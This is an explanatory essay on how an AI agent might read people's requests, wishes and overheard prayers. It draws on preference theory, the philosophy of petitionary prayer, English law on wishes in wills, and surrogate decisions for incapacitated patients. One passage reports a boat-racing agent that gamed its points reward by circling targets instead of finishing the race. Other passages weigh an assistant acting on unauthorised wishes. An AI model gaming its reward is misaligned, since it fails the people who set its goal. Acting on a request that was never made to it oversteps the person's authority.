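# Prayers, Wishes and Requests: How an AI Should Read What People Say They Want

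## Preferences, and the two ways of reading them

People express what they want through requests, spoken wishes and choices, such as taking one job over another, and many also pray for it. Anyone who acts for another person has to work out from all this what that person wants, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now have to do this too. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for its user, such as sending mail, filling in forms, and making bookings and payments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegating tasks to agents goes wrong, points out that people instruct agents in vague everyday language, which leaves the agents a good deal of discretion over how to do the job.

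What people say they want often differs from what they choose. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites work on this "attitude-behaviour gap" from as early as 1934, and explains that circumstances may constrain a choice, or a person may have given up one thing they value for another. A program that acts, rather than only answering questions, has to decide which to follow or stop and ask.

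### Why an instruction is never enough

The economists Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give a small example. A traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent does so, and the itinerary turns out to include an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. The ticket may well be nonrefundable. Economists have long studied the "principal-agent problem", in which someone who works for you has interests of their own that pull away from yours. Ellis and Huang describe a new form of it. The agent here need have no interests of its own, and the trouble starts with the principal, who cannot put the whole of what she prefers into words. (In their experiment, past choices conveyed people's preferences to an AI slightly better than written instructions did.)

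She could have capped the layover at four hours, but then the agent might have found her a connection that involves changing airports at three in the morning. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on the law and economics of contracts to argue that such fixes would never end. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes one, because nobody can foresee every state, thinking through the contingencies takes more effort than it is worth, and courts cannot verify everything. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People manage with such contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. An AI agent needs some substitute for law and custom, and much of that substitute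 has to be knowledge of what this particular person would prefer.

An agent that takes a request literally is still, in effect, assuming something about the person's preferences. The agent that bought the cheapest ticket acted exactly as it would have for a traveller who did not care how long her layover was.

Current agents fill such gaps unevenly. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tests agents on requests with missing details, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find the restaurant in the user's past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and party size, which the history doesn't settle. Ning and colleagues ran seven agents on 130 such tasks, all written for one fictional phone user with 3,051 recorded past events. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 91.6% on carrying out the required operations but got only 47.7% of the tasks entirely right.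 It asked for about 44% of the details that only the user could supply. When the researchers added a phase for clarifying questions, agents could ask more and succeed more often, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary.

In the benchmark, every missing detail has a right answer by design, either in the history or in the simulated user's instructions. This makes the agents' task easier than it would be with real people, who do not always have an answer ready.

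### Preference, utility and reward

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that a preference always compares things and that it belongs to somebody, which separates it from the claim that one thing is simply better than another. "She would rather pay $900 and wait two hours than pay $700 and wait twenty" is a preference, and the order for the cheapest flight did not convey it. "She wants a cheap flight" is not yet a preference because it doesn't compare options.

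Theorists write A ≻ B for "A is preferred to B", and they usually assume that a person's preferences are complete (of any two options, she either ranks one higher or holds them equal) and transitive (if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C). Real preferences can violate both assumptions, but incompleteness matters most to anyone trying to read them. Sometimes a person hasn't thought about the options, and a little reflection would reveal her preference. Sometimes reflection could lead her to different answers, and nothing yet determines which. And some options differ so much that she cannot compare them; the encyclopedia's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. The ranking a system searches for may therefore not exist.

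Utility is a way of writing preferences down as numbers. A utility function u gives each option a number so that

u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B.

In this simple form only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 is equivalent to 100, 7, 1. To express how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, theorists use gambles. Give the short-layover flight a utility of 1 and not travelling a utility of 0. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between the long-layover ticket for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the short-layover flight and a 40% chance of not travelling. The long-layover ticket then has a utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. In older economics "utility" meant a quantity of pleasure, but the modern number represents only the ranking.

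A reward function, likewise, is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome (in most technical work, to each combination of a situation and an action). Researchers use it to represent what a person wants, but engineers also give one to a system as its goal, and that use can go wrong. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as the reward. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount, the system learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race. The rewards were right for the situations the designers had in mind, which did not include this one.

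### Words and choices as evidence

A stated preference is what a person says she prefers, in speech, in writing or in a survey. The order to the flight agent is an example. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from her choices. In the simplest version, if she picks X when she could have picked Y, the observer infers that she ranks X at least as high as Y. So a traveller who books the long layover when the short one has sold out reveals nothing about which of the two she prefers.

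The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop all talk of what goes on in people's minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him that far. An obvious difficulty is that people seem to have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as winning a particular lottery prize or how Paradise is laid out. One can ask them, but then it is open to dispute what the answer is: a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, or one more piece of behaviour to interpret along with the rest. (The same two terms also appear in research on the preferences of AI models themselves, such as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, which is a different question.)

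Value learning methods let an AI system infer what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares this to teaching a computer to recognise cats. Nobody can write out by hand a rule that picks cats out of a video, so programmers train a system on examples, and he thinks a system may need to learn what people value in the same indirect way. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals from their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that these methods assume people act effectively to get what they want. That is a strong assumption, since people often put off tasks they want to finish. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), training language models on feedback also rests on revealed preference theory. However, a person who marks one of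 two answers as better is arguably both choosing and stating an opinion.

Soares also warns that a system can know what someone intended and still not act on it, however good its inference. Humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. Someone has to build the system to act on what it has learned. An assistant in ordinary use must first consider whether it is entitled to act on that knowledge.

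### Six things an AI might follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI's conduct might be aligned to. The table summarizes them and shows how an AI aligned to each would handle the order for the cheapest flight.

| Target | The agent does | The cheapest flight to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | The lowest fare on sale, whatever the layover |
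| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | A low fare on a route that a traveller would put up with |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | A dearer ticket, if she has regularly paid more for short layovers |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | The ticket she would pick with every route and refund rule in front of her |
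| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for her | The flight that leaves her rested and solvent, or no flight |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | A flight that also passes a moral test, for instance on harm to others |

Gabriel finds fault with each entry on the list in turn. Instructions can be taken too literally, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Intentions can be ill-informed or wicked. The preferences people reveal through their choices sometimes harm them, and people who have had little may learn to want little. Using informed preferences requires somebody to correct the preferences people actually show, and a perfectly informed person can still want to hurt someone. Acting in a person's interest can also be wrong, since stealing may be in someone's interest even when they aren't entitled to steal.

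Gabriel settles on values, partly because a moral principle can combine the other entries. Mill's harm principle, for instance, lets people do as they wish until they harm someone else, so what they say they want still counts for a lot. This choice raises two new problems, which values to use and who gets to pick them. Because people's moral beliefs differ so widely, Gabriel thinks the answer lies in a fair procedure for choosing principles.

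At the top of the list, the agent works from what the person has said, and a little further down from what she has done. From informed preferences onwards, it works from things she has neither said nor done, so more and more of the answer has to come from the system or whoever designed it. The errors Gabriel wants to prevent are real, but each correction gives some of the decision to someone else.

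Later writers have mostly kept the list and argued about the preferences in the middle of it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the six targets and observes that developers in practice rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, while a consensus is forming that revealed preferences are not enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects preferences as the target, whether those of a user, a developer or humanity at large. It proposes that an AI should meet the standards that go with its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On that view, the flight agent should act as a good travel agent would and mention the layover before taking the money.

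### Ines

All of this assumes that someone has given an order. Suppose instead that a woman named Ines prays aloud at night to get a job in Lisbon. Her application for the job has sat unfinished for three weeks. An AI assistant that hears her has access to her mail and could finish the application and submit it.

She says in her prayer that she would rather have the job than not. Her conduct seems to count against this, since she could have finished the form on any of those evenings and did something else. By the simple rule for revealed preference, she ranked leaving the form alone at least as high as finishing it. But she is praying for an outcome she can't choose, because the employer decides who gets the job, while the form is a task she can choose to do. Several explanations fit the three weeks it has sat in her drafts folder. She may want the job badly and dread the form. Perhaps she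 thinks she has no chance, or is waiting for a former boss to answer a letter. She may also enjoy praying for Lisbon more than she would enjoy living there.

The assistant could harm Ines by acting or by doing nothing. An application is hard to take back once sent, and it goes out under her name. If the assistant does nothing, the job may go to somebody else, and Ines may wonder what the assistant is for. May it treat the prayer as a request and send the application? If not, what may it do with what it has heard?

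## Whether a prayer is a request, and to whom

When Ines prays for the job in Lisbon, she is making a request, but she is making it to God, and the assistant in the room only overhears it. Whether that is a reason for the assistant not to act on the prayer depends on what a person does by asking, besides showing what she wants.

### What makes something a request

The philosopher John Searle gave the classic analysis of requests in *Speech Acts* (1969). On his account, a request needs an addressee and concerns a future act of that addressee. The addressee must be able to perform the act, the speaker must believe this, and it must not be obvious to both of them that the addressee would do it anyway. A sincere speaker wants the act done, and her words count as an attempt to get the addressee to do it. "Please finish the Lisbon form tonight", said to the assistant, meets every condition.

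Wishes, hopes, commands and vows all differ from requests. "I wish I lived in Lisbon" expresses a want without asking anyone to act on it. Hoping doesn't require speech, since Ines can hope for the job just by wanting it and thinking it possible. A command is like a request, except that the speaker claims authority over the hearer, who is not free to say no. With a vow, the speaker takes on an obligation of her own. If Ines promises God a tenth of her first salary in Lisbon, that promise is between her and God, and an assistant with access to her bank account would be badly mistaken to set up the transfer.

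*The Puzzle of Petitionary Prayer* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder 2010) adds a further condition for making a request, that the speaker must not think her words will make no difference. If someone at dinner announces that nothing she says will affect what you do, and then says "Please pass the salt", she is insulting you, joking, or at best letting you know that she would like some salt. By this test, Ines asks nothing of the assistant when she prays, because if she thinks of it at all, she assumes it will do nothing.

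That could change if the assistant made a habit of acting on the prayers it overheard. Ines would soon learn that it sends forms when she prays aloud, and she might then start praying at the device, or stop praying aloud.

### What asking adds

Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder also describe a neighbour waiting at the kerb with a suitcase, looking anxiously at his watch. You can see from your desk that his ride is late. You have a deadline, and your reasons for offering him a lift exactly balance your reasons for carrying on working, so you do nothing wrong by staying at your desk. Two minutes later he rings the bell and asks for a lift. You have learned nothing new, but now it would be wrong to refuse.

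They use the philosopher Geoffrey Cupit's account to explain how a request can do this. Someone who asks for help trusts the other person to treat her request as a reason to help, and she risks looking foolish if he doesn't. We ought not to degrade people who have made themselves vulnerable to us in this way, so we ought to give their requests some weight. At least one critic has tried to restrict the account to personal relationships. Ines hasn't taken that risk with the assistant, so it doesn't snub her by leaving the form alone.

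The neighbour's request gives you a reason to act. You didn't need his permission to offer a lift, because he could have turned it down. But suppose his suitcase is still in his locked house and you have a key. Even if you can plainly see that he wants it, you shouldn't let yourself in until he asks you to. His pacing at the kerb is evidence of what he wants, but only his asking you gives you authorisation, which is permission for a particular agent to act on someone's behalf. Sending an application in Ines's name is more like going into the house than offering a lift.

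A person can give evidence of a want without authorising anyone, and she can authorise something she hardly wants.

| What Ines does | Evidence that she wants the job | Authorisation to send the form |
|---|---|---|
| Prays aloud for the job | Some | None |
| Says to the assistant, "I wish that form would finish itself" | Some, though mostly that she is sick of the form | Unclear: people do make requests by hinting, so the assistant should ask |
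| Tells the assistant to fill in the form and let her read it | Strong | None yet, only permission to fill it in |
| Tells the assistant to send it, because otherwise her mother will never let the matter drop | Weak | Full |

The philosophy of petitionary prayer, in which people ask God for things, is a good place to study what asking adds, because God is supposed to have all the evidence already. *Petitionary Prayer* (Stump 1979), which launched the present debate, presents the field's central puzzle as an argument that Stump goes on to reject. According to the argument, a perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful being always makes the world better when it can and never makes it worse. What a person prays for would make the world either better or worse. God will do it unasked if it would make the world better, and won't do it however hard the person prays if it would make the world worse,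 so petitionary prayer changes nothing.

Most replies hold that it can be better to give someone a thing because she asked than to give it unasked. Stump's own reply concerns friendship between very unequal parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Petitionary Prayer* summarises it this way: God would spoil people by answering every prayer automatically, and would overwhelm them by providing every good thing before they asked. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder imagine a similar case, in which a mother could announce a game of chess but waits for her son William to suggest one, because then he has taken some initiative in learning the game and in getting on with her.

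In *God and Prayer*, a survey of the debate, Davison (2022) recounts Brian Embry's version of the reply. A rich benefactor promises to help you where possible, provided you write and ask. By waiting for the letter, the benefactor avoids meddling in your affairs. Davison reads Stump similarly, as saying that God may hold back out of respect for people's autonomy because that is the right way to treat them, regardless of any good effects.

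These replies are weakest for the most serious needs. Davison thinks it would be strange for God to let a mother of five die of cancer because nobody happened to pray for her, and people often think it better to help someone who hasn't asked or can't. He concludes that each reply works for some prayers and that none clearly covers them all. But they easily handle a prayer about a job in Lisbon. If a being that knew everything about Ines could still have good reason to wait until she asked, an assistant that knows her mail and calendar has at least as much reason to wait.

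### Petition, thanks and "thy will be done"

Much of prayer involves no asking. Davison observes that people express attitudes to God, or to what God has done, in prayers of thanks, praise and lament, and that they confess in order to change how they stand with God. If Ines had said "Thank you for that week in Lisbon", or "Why do you leave me to rot in this office?", an assistant could have learned something about her, but she would not have asked for anything. In practice, the kinds of prayer overlap. A lament can easily become a plea for relief, and one of the Howard-Snyders reports that when a bear charged his camp at 3:20 a.m., his prayer consisted of a scream, some swearing and the word "Help!"

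Davison also describes "quasi-petitionary" prayer, which resembles petition but doesn't ask God to do anything. While camping in the Michigan wilderness, he lost track of his twelve-year-old son, and as it began to get dark he petitioned God for the boy's safe return. He then imagines having turned to God with the same fear but without making a request. He thinks this could still give God a reason to act, because someone who shares a worry invites the other to take it on. People also share worries with friends without asking for anything. Ines might tell a friend about the unfinished form because she wanted sympathy, and be annoyed if the friend got out a laptop to finish it.

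Even a plain petition often comes with a condition. On the night before his crucifixion, according to Luke's gospel, Jesus asked God to take the cup of suffering from him if God was willing, and added "not my will, but yours be done". Many Jewish prayers open with "May it be Your will that", which has much the same effect. Someone who prays like this asks for X provided that God wants it too. (Philosophers differ over the line "Thy will be done" in the Lord's Prayer. Stump takes it as a request in its own right, for a time when everyone on earth does only good, while Davison suspects that many people use it just to express their readiness to accept whatever comes.)

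If Ines says "let me have Lisbon, if it is your will", she is leaving the decision to God. The assistant can't tell whether her condition holds. If it sent the form anyway, it would ignore that condition, and if it worked out for itself whether Lisbon would be good for her, it would be making a decision she had left to God. A believer might answer that God could still make the employer turn her down, but the same reasoning would allow the assistant to resign from her present job for her and rely on God to correct any mistake.

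Other petitions are so broad that they leave nearly everything to the one who hears them. In the litany from the Book of Common Prayer that Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder quote at the start of their paper, worshippers ask for justice and peace on earth and for relief for anyone in trouble, without saying how. Davison sees a good reason for praying this way, since people can know that a situation is going badly without knowing what would improve it. An AI that tried to fulfil such a prayer would have to choose the end as well as the means.

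### The case for acting on a prayer

Bowsher (2019), in *It used to be monks. Will machines now pray for you?*, considers whether an AI might carry a human petition to God. He is an Anglican chaplain, and he compares such a system to a votive candle, which goes on burning after the person who lit it has gone home. In that picture the machine passes prayers on. The case for having it grant them can be put in four steps, which are a reconstruction and not any one writer's argument:

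1. A prayer for X shows that the person wants X.
2. Asking for X authorises whoever can bring it about.
3. The AI can bring X about, and it exists to help.
4. So it should bring X about.

The first premise is roughly true, but prayers match wants less closely than they seem to. The philosopher Kate Finley, whose examples Davison discusses, imagines a woman who prays for a job as a teacher because she thinks it would fulfil her. God gives her work as an artist instead, and she finds that very fulfilling. Finley is inclined to say that God has answered the prayer, because the woman really cared about fulfilment, and the teaching job was her guess at how to get it. Ines may be guessing too. If her aim is to get away from her manager, a transfer to another floor might be enough.

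Sometimes, too, a person wants God to be the one to act. In the Book of Judges, Gideon lays a fleece on the ground and asks God to wet it with dew while the earth around it stays dry, as a sign that God will save Israel. If a servant had secretly wet the fleece, it would have matched Gideon's description but would not have been a sign from God. Stump contrasts this with a mother who prays for her sick son. What matters to the mother is that he gets well, so a doctor who cures him gives her what she prayed for. Ines's prayer looks more like the mother's, though she might also like to feel that the job came from God.

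People also leave many of their wants out of their prayers. Davison recalls sitting with his dying sister while his wife had a new lump in her breast examined. He felt drawn to pray for a good result for his wife but not for his sister's recovery. He thinks this was probably because only his wife's outcome still seemed undecided. Anyone who read his prayers as a complete list of his wants would have wrongly concluded that he didn't want his sister to recover. He also notes that people pray about things over which they have little or no control, and that nobody asks God to pass the salt. Ines, likewise, prayed for the job and not for a finished form.

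D. Z. Phillips, a philosopher of religion, would have gone much further. According to Stump, he held that all "real" petitionary prayer reduces to "Thy will be done". On this view, prayer is not an attempt to get results, so a prayer for X would not show that the person is trying to get X. That would defeat the first premise. However, his account fits few of the people whose prayers an assistant might overhear, if Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder are right that most practising believers assume that asking God for something can affect what God does.

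The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is false. A request is made to someone in particular. If Ines asks her brother for a loan and a bank clerk overhears, the clerk isn't entitled to open a credit line in her name, because she didn't ask him. This is true even though he knows what she wants and can get her the money when her brother can't.

Prayer is further complicated because the person may never find out who acted. Davison describes a case in which several people pray at 11:05 for a woman named Misty, and her back pain disappears at just that time. One explanation he lists is that God does not exist but a lesser deity called Nous does, and that Nous heard the prayers meant for God and healed her. He argues from this case that people can seldom know that a particular prayer has been answered. An assistant that sent Ines's form without telling her would be in the same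 position as Nous. Ines would be invited to interview for a job she had never applied for, and might thank God for it until she found the application in her sent mail.

The same thing could happen on a larger scale. Isaac Choi, another philosopher Davison discusses, mentions someone who prayed for a white house to rent, with a white picket fence and a grassy front yard, within two or three miles of campus and below a certain rent, and who soon found one. Choi argues that such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and so supports the belief that God answered. Davison was already sceptical. If devices in people's homes picked up their prayers and searched the listings, there would be an ordinary explanation for the match, and some believers would lose one of the ways they think they recognise an answer.

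A defender could try to repair the premise by arguing that God works through others, as many believers think. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro argues that it is good in itself for one agent's help to reach people through another. Ines might then see the assistant as God's way of answering her. But a neighbour who believed that God had sent him would normally knock and offer help, and Ines could refuse it. The repaired premise therefore supports only an offer of help from the assistant.

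If Ines had fallen down the stairs and was praying for help, the assistant should call an ambulance because she needs one. It should call just as quickly if she were groaning or cursing, so emergencies don't support the premise, even though they can make it look true. Hospitals face a harder case when patients or their families are hoping for a miracle.

As for the third premise, the assistant can send a form, but it can't give Ines the job she prayed for. The claim that it "exists to help" also doesn't settle whether it should send the form unasked, since a locksmith is in business to open doors and still waits for the householder to call.

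Even a genuine request from the right person gives the hearer only a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. In the philosophy of prayer, Alexander Pruss, whom Davison quotes, likewise thinks that a request for something good always gives the one asked a reason to provide it, unless something like a promise to someone else rules that reason out. Cohoe's *How Could Prayer Make a Difference?* counts a request as answered if it carries weight in the deliberations of the person asked. Neither view requires God to do whatever people ask. Some philosophers add that God turns down certain prayers because God knows how badly things would go if they were granted, but an assistant wouldn't have that knowledge.

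The argument fails, then, but the assistant has still learned something from the prayer. Suppose Ines tells it the next morning to clear out her drafts folder. Taken literally, that instruction covers the Lisbon form. Because the assistant heard her pray for the job, it has good reason to check with her before deleting the form. It would be using the prayer as evidence of what she meant by something she did ask it to do. She may not like to discover that it was listening, but here it could avoid the problem by pointing out that the folder contains an unfinished job application, which it would know even if she had never prayed.

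### Hard cases

Some prayers seem to have no definite addressee. Mawson, in *Praying To Stop Being an Atheist*, argues that many atheists ought to pray, as a kind of experiment. He compares the atheist to someone in a dark room that some people say contains a wise old man. She can easily call out "Is anyone there?" and listen. Mawson thinks she has a duty to try if she considers it important whether God exists, gives God's existence more than a negligible probability, and has no good reason to expect that she would mistake an echo for a reply. Other duties may outweigh this one.

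Mawson borrows the idea from Anthony Kenny, who likened an agnostic at prayer to a man adrift in the ocean who cries for help though nobody may hear. The man in the ocean is calling to anyone who can pull him out, so if a drone with a rope hears him, it is one of those he is asking, and he has authorised it to rescue him. But Mawson's atheist is calling to God in particular, and one of the prayers he suggests for her is "I believe you're not there. Help my unbelief."

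A voice assistant that answered her would spoil the experiment. It is only worth running, Mawson explains, if it tends to make her believe that someone is there if, and only if, someone is. He thinks most people can dismiss the danger of being fooled, because they aren't so suggestible as to take an echo for a voice. But he is picturing a room that contains the wise old man or nobody, and an assistant would reply in either case. It would also take away the silence, which Mawson counts as some evidence that there is no God. If the assistant speaks at all, it should make clear what it is. (Someone who types a prayer into a chatbot has at least chosen to put her words to a machine.)

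A prayer for courage raises a different difficulty. Suppose Ines prays for the courage to send the application, and the assistant sends it for her. She is no braver than she was. Finley might ask what the courage was for. If Ines only wanted the application sent, the assistant has given her what she wanted, but if she is tired of being someone who can't finish things, it has taken away her chance to finish one. Only she could say which, and she may not know. The mother who waited for William to suggest chess also wanted something for him that he could get only by acting himself, so she could not have given it to him by setting up the board.

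The four-step argument leads to an unacceptable conclusion when applied to prayers against enemies. Saul Smilansky, a moral philosopher who published a paper on morally doubtful prayers in 2012, gives the example of a girl at a boarding school who prays for her head teacher to die a cruel death. She may well want it, at least that night. If asking for X authorised whoever can bring it about, she would have authorised a capable enough AI to commit murder. Adding "unless X is harmful" to the argument is the obvious remedy, but people who would never hurt anyone themselves sometimes pray for terrible things, and this feels safe partly because God will presumably take no notice. An AI that treated the girl's prayer as an order would remove the protection she was counting on.

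Suppose a man named Tomás uses the same assistant and also prays for the post in Lisbon. If the AI should bring about whatever people pray for, it should get the job for each of them, which is impossible. Davison cites a suggestion by Ryan Matthew Parker and Bradley Rettler that prayers may work as tiebreakers when God finds two possible worlds equally good. An assistant shouldn't break this tie, because the choice belongs to the employer. But if each applicant just asks the assistant to send a form, it can do what both ask, even though only one of them can get the job.

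Smilansky is mainly concerned with prayers that seem perfectly decent. In one of his cases, a mother prays for an organ that will save her son, though she can only get it if somebody else's child dies, perhaps in a motorcycle accident. In another, a man caught on a mountain prays that an avalanche will miss him, though he believes it will then hit a village. Neither of them would kill anyone. But Smilansky argues that they are trying to bring something about by praying, so we should judge their prayers as we judge other actions, and that by this standard the prayers are doubtful.

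The natural reply is that the mother can pray for the organ and trust God not to supply it by doing wrong. Smilansky doubts that most people in her situation think this way, and he thinks the reply would excuse too much. The girl at the boarding school could say the same, and so could a man who fires a gun at someone and leaves it to God to stop the bullet. His critics answer that the gunman's case is different, because believers commonly hold that God never does evil but often allows people to do it. Someone who asks God for a thing therefore has a safeguard that someone who acts for himself lacks.

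Another reply compares the mother to a patient who asks to go on a transplant list. If he gets an organ, someone lower on the list may die for lack of it, but he does nothing wrong by asking, because he can rely on the hospital to set the priorities. Smilansky answers that the patient is asking for something unobjectionable, while the mother is hoping for a death. She prays in the same way whether her son is in a city hospital or a small rural one. In a city, where fatal accidents are certain to happen, she might be said to hope only that one happens in time. But if the rural hospital sees one such accident a month and her son needs the organ today, she is hoping for a death that would probably not otherwise occur.

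Smilansky seems right about the man on the mountain, if the man really believes that the village will be hit and prays anyway. The mother has a better defence, as long as she trusts God to decide between her son and the others, as the hospital does for the patient on its list. That defence depends on whom she is asking. If an AI that could move patients up a transplant list took her prayer as an instruction, it would either put her son ahead of the others because she had prayed, or have to decide for itself which of them should live.

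## How courts and hospitals read wishes

English judges have interpreted the wishes of the dead for centuries, and doctors now do something similar for unconscious patients. Neither can ask the person what they meant, and both have had to decide when the person's words oblige somebody to act and when they only express a preference. Judges and doctors have reached rather different answers.

### Wishes in wills

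Lawyers call phrases such as "I wish", "I hope" and "I request" precatory, from a Latin verb meaning to beg or pray. Suppose a man leaves his house to his wife and adds, "I hope she will pass it on to our nephew." If those words bind her, she holds the house on trust, meaning she owns it in name but must keep it for the nephew, who can sue her if she sells it and spends the money. If they don't bind her, she owns the house outright and can do what she likes with it.

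For a long time English courts tended to read precatory words (words of wish or request) as creating a trust. One reason was a rule, which Parliament changed in 1830, that let an executor keep any property the will failed to dispose of. Judges disliked this result, so they seized on any sign that the testator (the person making the will) had wanted someone else to benefit. This habit continued after the rule changed. As late as 1859, according to vLex's report of *Bernard v Minshull*, precatory words could stop the recipient from keeping the property if the testator had intended a trust, even when nobody could establish whom it was for.

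By then the courts had begun to change their approach. In Knight v Knight (1840), a landowner had left his estates to his brother and written that he trusted to the justice of his successors to keep them in the male line. When the estates passed out of that line, a male relative sued. The judge, Lord Langdale, found no trust and set out the test that English lawyers still learn as the "three certainties". The words must be imperative, and it must be clear what property they cover and who is to benefit.

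In Lambe v Eames (1871), a man had left his estate to his widow to dispose of as she thought best, for herself and her family. The appeal judges held that it was hers outright. One of them, Sir William James, complained of the "officious kindness" with which earlier courts had imposed trusts that the father of the family never meant to create. Digestible Notes' *Certainty of Intention* describes a similar case, Re Adams and the Kensington Vestry (1884), in which a man left property to his wife "in full confidence" that she would do right by his children, and she received it free of any trust. According to PastPaperHero's *Re Adams and the Kensington Vestry*, words like "shall" and "must" can now create a trust, but expressions of hope or confidence can't without a clear intention to impose a legal duty.

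A list of words can't settle every case, though. In 1905 the House of Lords found a trust in another will that used the phrase "in full confidence", because that testator also directed what should happen to the property if his wife did not leave it to his nieces. *Peter Wilkinson v Jacqueline Ann Kirkham & Ors*, a 2026 judgment published by The National Archives, confirms that judges still look for the testator's intention in the meaning of the words in their setting. LexisNexis' *Are wishes in wills binding?* (2025) gives the example of land left with a wish that it remain in agricultural use. If the will contains nothing stronger, the new owner can normally sell to a housebuilder.

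Someone who wants to guide people without binding them can write a letter of wishes. A father might put money into a trust for his children, let the trustees decide who gets what and when, and tell them in a separate letter that he would like them to pay for education before houses. The trustees ought to take the letter into account, but they may depart from it, for instance if one of the children falls ill. He can replace the letter later without witnesses. The letter is useful only because another document has already given the trustees power over the money, and it doesn't authorize anyone else who reads it to act.

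Lawyers also use the word "prayer". In a lawsuit, the prayer for relief is the part of the claimant's written case that lists what she wants the court to order, such as $50,000 in damages. Under the US federal rules, if the court gives judgment by default because the defendant never responded, it can't award more than she demanded or a different kind of remedy. The defendant may have stayed away because he was willing to lose $50,000. If he contests the case, the court should give the winner whatever she is entitled to, even if she never asked for it. So a judge can go beyond the wording of the request, but only when the person who would pay for it has had a chance to object.

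### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

A court can decide that a wish isn't binding and let the widow keep the house. A hospital has no neutral default like this, because keeping an unconscious patient on a ventilator is as much a decision as switching it off. Most people don't leave an advance directive, a document stating what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide, and the directives that exist often don't cover what happens. A surrogate, usually the next of kin, then has to decide.

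*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the two standards that surrogates follow. Substituted judgement requires them to choose what the patient would have chosen, while the best-interests standard requires them to choose what would be best for the patient's well-being. The Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* gives a common order of priority, in which relatives or legal representatives first try to work out the patient's presumed wishes. If that is impossible in an emergency, doctors act in the patient's best interests. English law, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, starts from best interests but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, so the two standards overlap in practice.

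*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgement into a factual question and a moral claim. The question is what this patient would have decided in these circumstances. The claim is that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. A loving surrogate who accepts the moral claim can still be wrong about what the patient would have decided.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, measured how often that happens. It pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked patients whether they would want a given treatment. They separately asked the surrogates to predict the patients' answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked themselves did no better than relatives whom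 the law would have appointed, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either.

*I Wish I Knew* adds that such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. Part of the problem may be that people rely on their own preferences. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships made hypothetical end-of-life choices and predicted that their partners would choose much the same.

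*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. This overstates the finding, since surrogates did better than the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The article's better point is that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, so a surrogate who remembers perfectly what her husband said two years ago may still be wrong about what he wants now.

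### When the family is praying for a miracle

*Honoring Black Hopes* (Stonestreet, Antunes and Elk, 2022) describes a husband at Duke University Hospital whose wife's doctor had said she would die. The husband told Stonestreet, then a trainee chaplain, that a higher power would decide that, and asked him to pray for a miracle. This was a request to Stonestreet, but it was for a prayer and included no instruction about the wife's treatment.

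Others use the word "miracle" differently. According to CAPC's *Embracing the Beauty and Tension of Miracle Language*, families may be calling on God to act, stating their faith, coping with the news, or taking control from the medical team and giving it to God. Shinall, Stahl and Bibler, in *Addressing a patient's hope for a miracle*, advise clinicians to find out which hopes, fears and commitments lie behind the word before they respond.

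The AMEN protocol, from Cooper, Ferguson and colleagues (2014), in *AMEN in Challenging Conversations*, is a widely taught way of responding to families who hope for a miracle. The letters stand for affirm, meet, educate and no matter what. Thompson (2018), in *The AMEN Protocol*, gives sample phrases. The clinician affirms the hope ("I am hopeful too"), meets the family where they are ("I also hope you will be healed"), and says that she also wants to discuss some medical issues. Finally, she promises to stay with them whatever happens. This lets her discuss treatment without arguing with the prayer. The two need not conflict, since *Hope and despair in cancer and other illnesses* observes that hope for a miracle often goes along with realistic planning.

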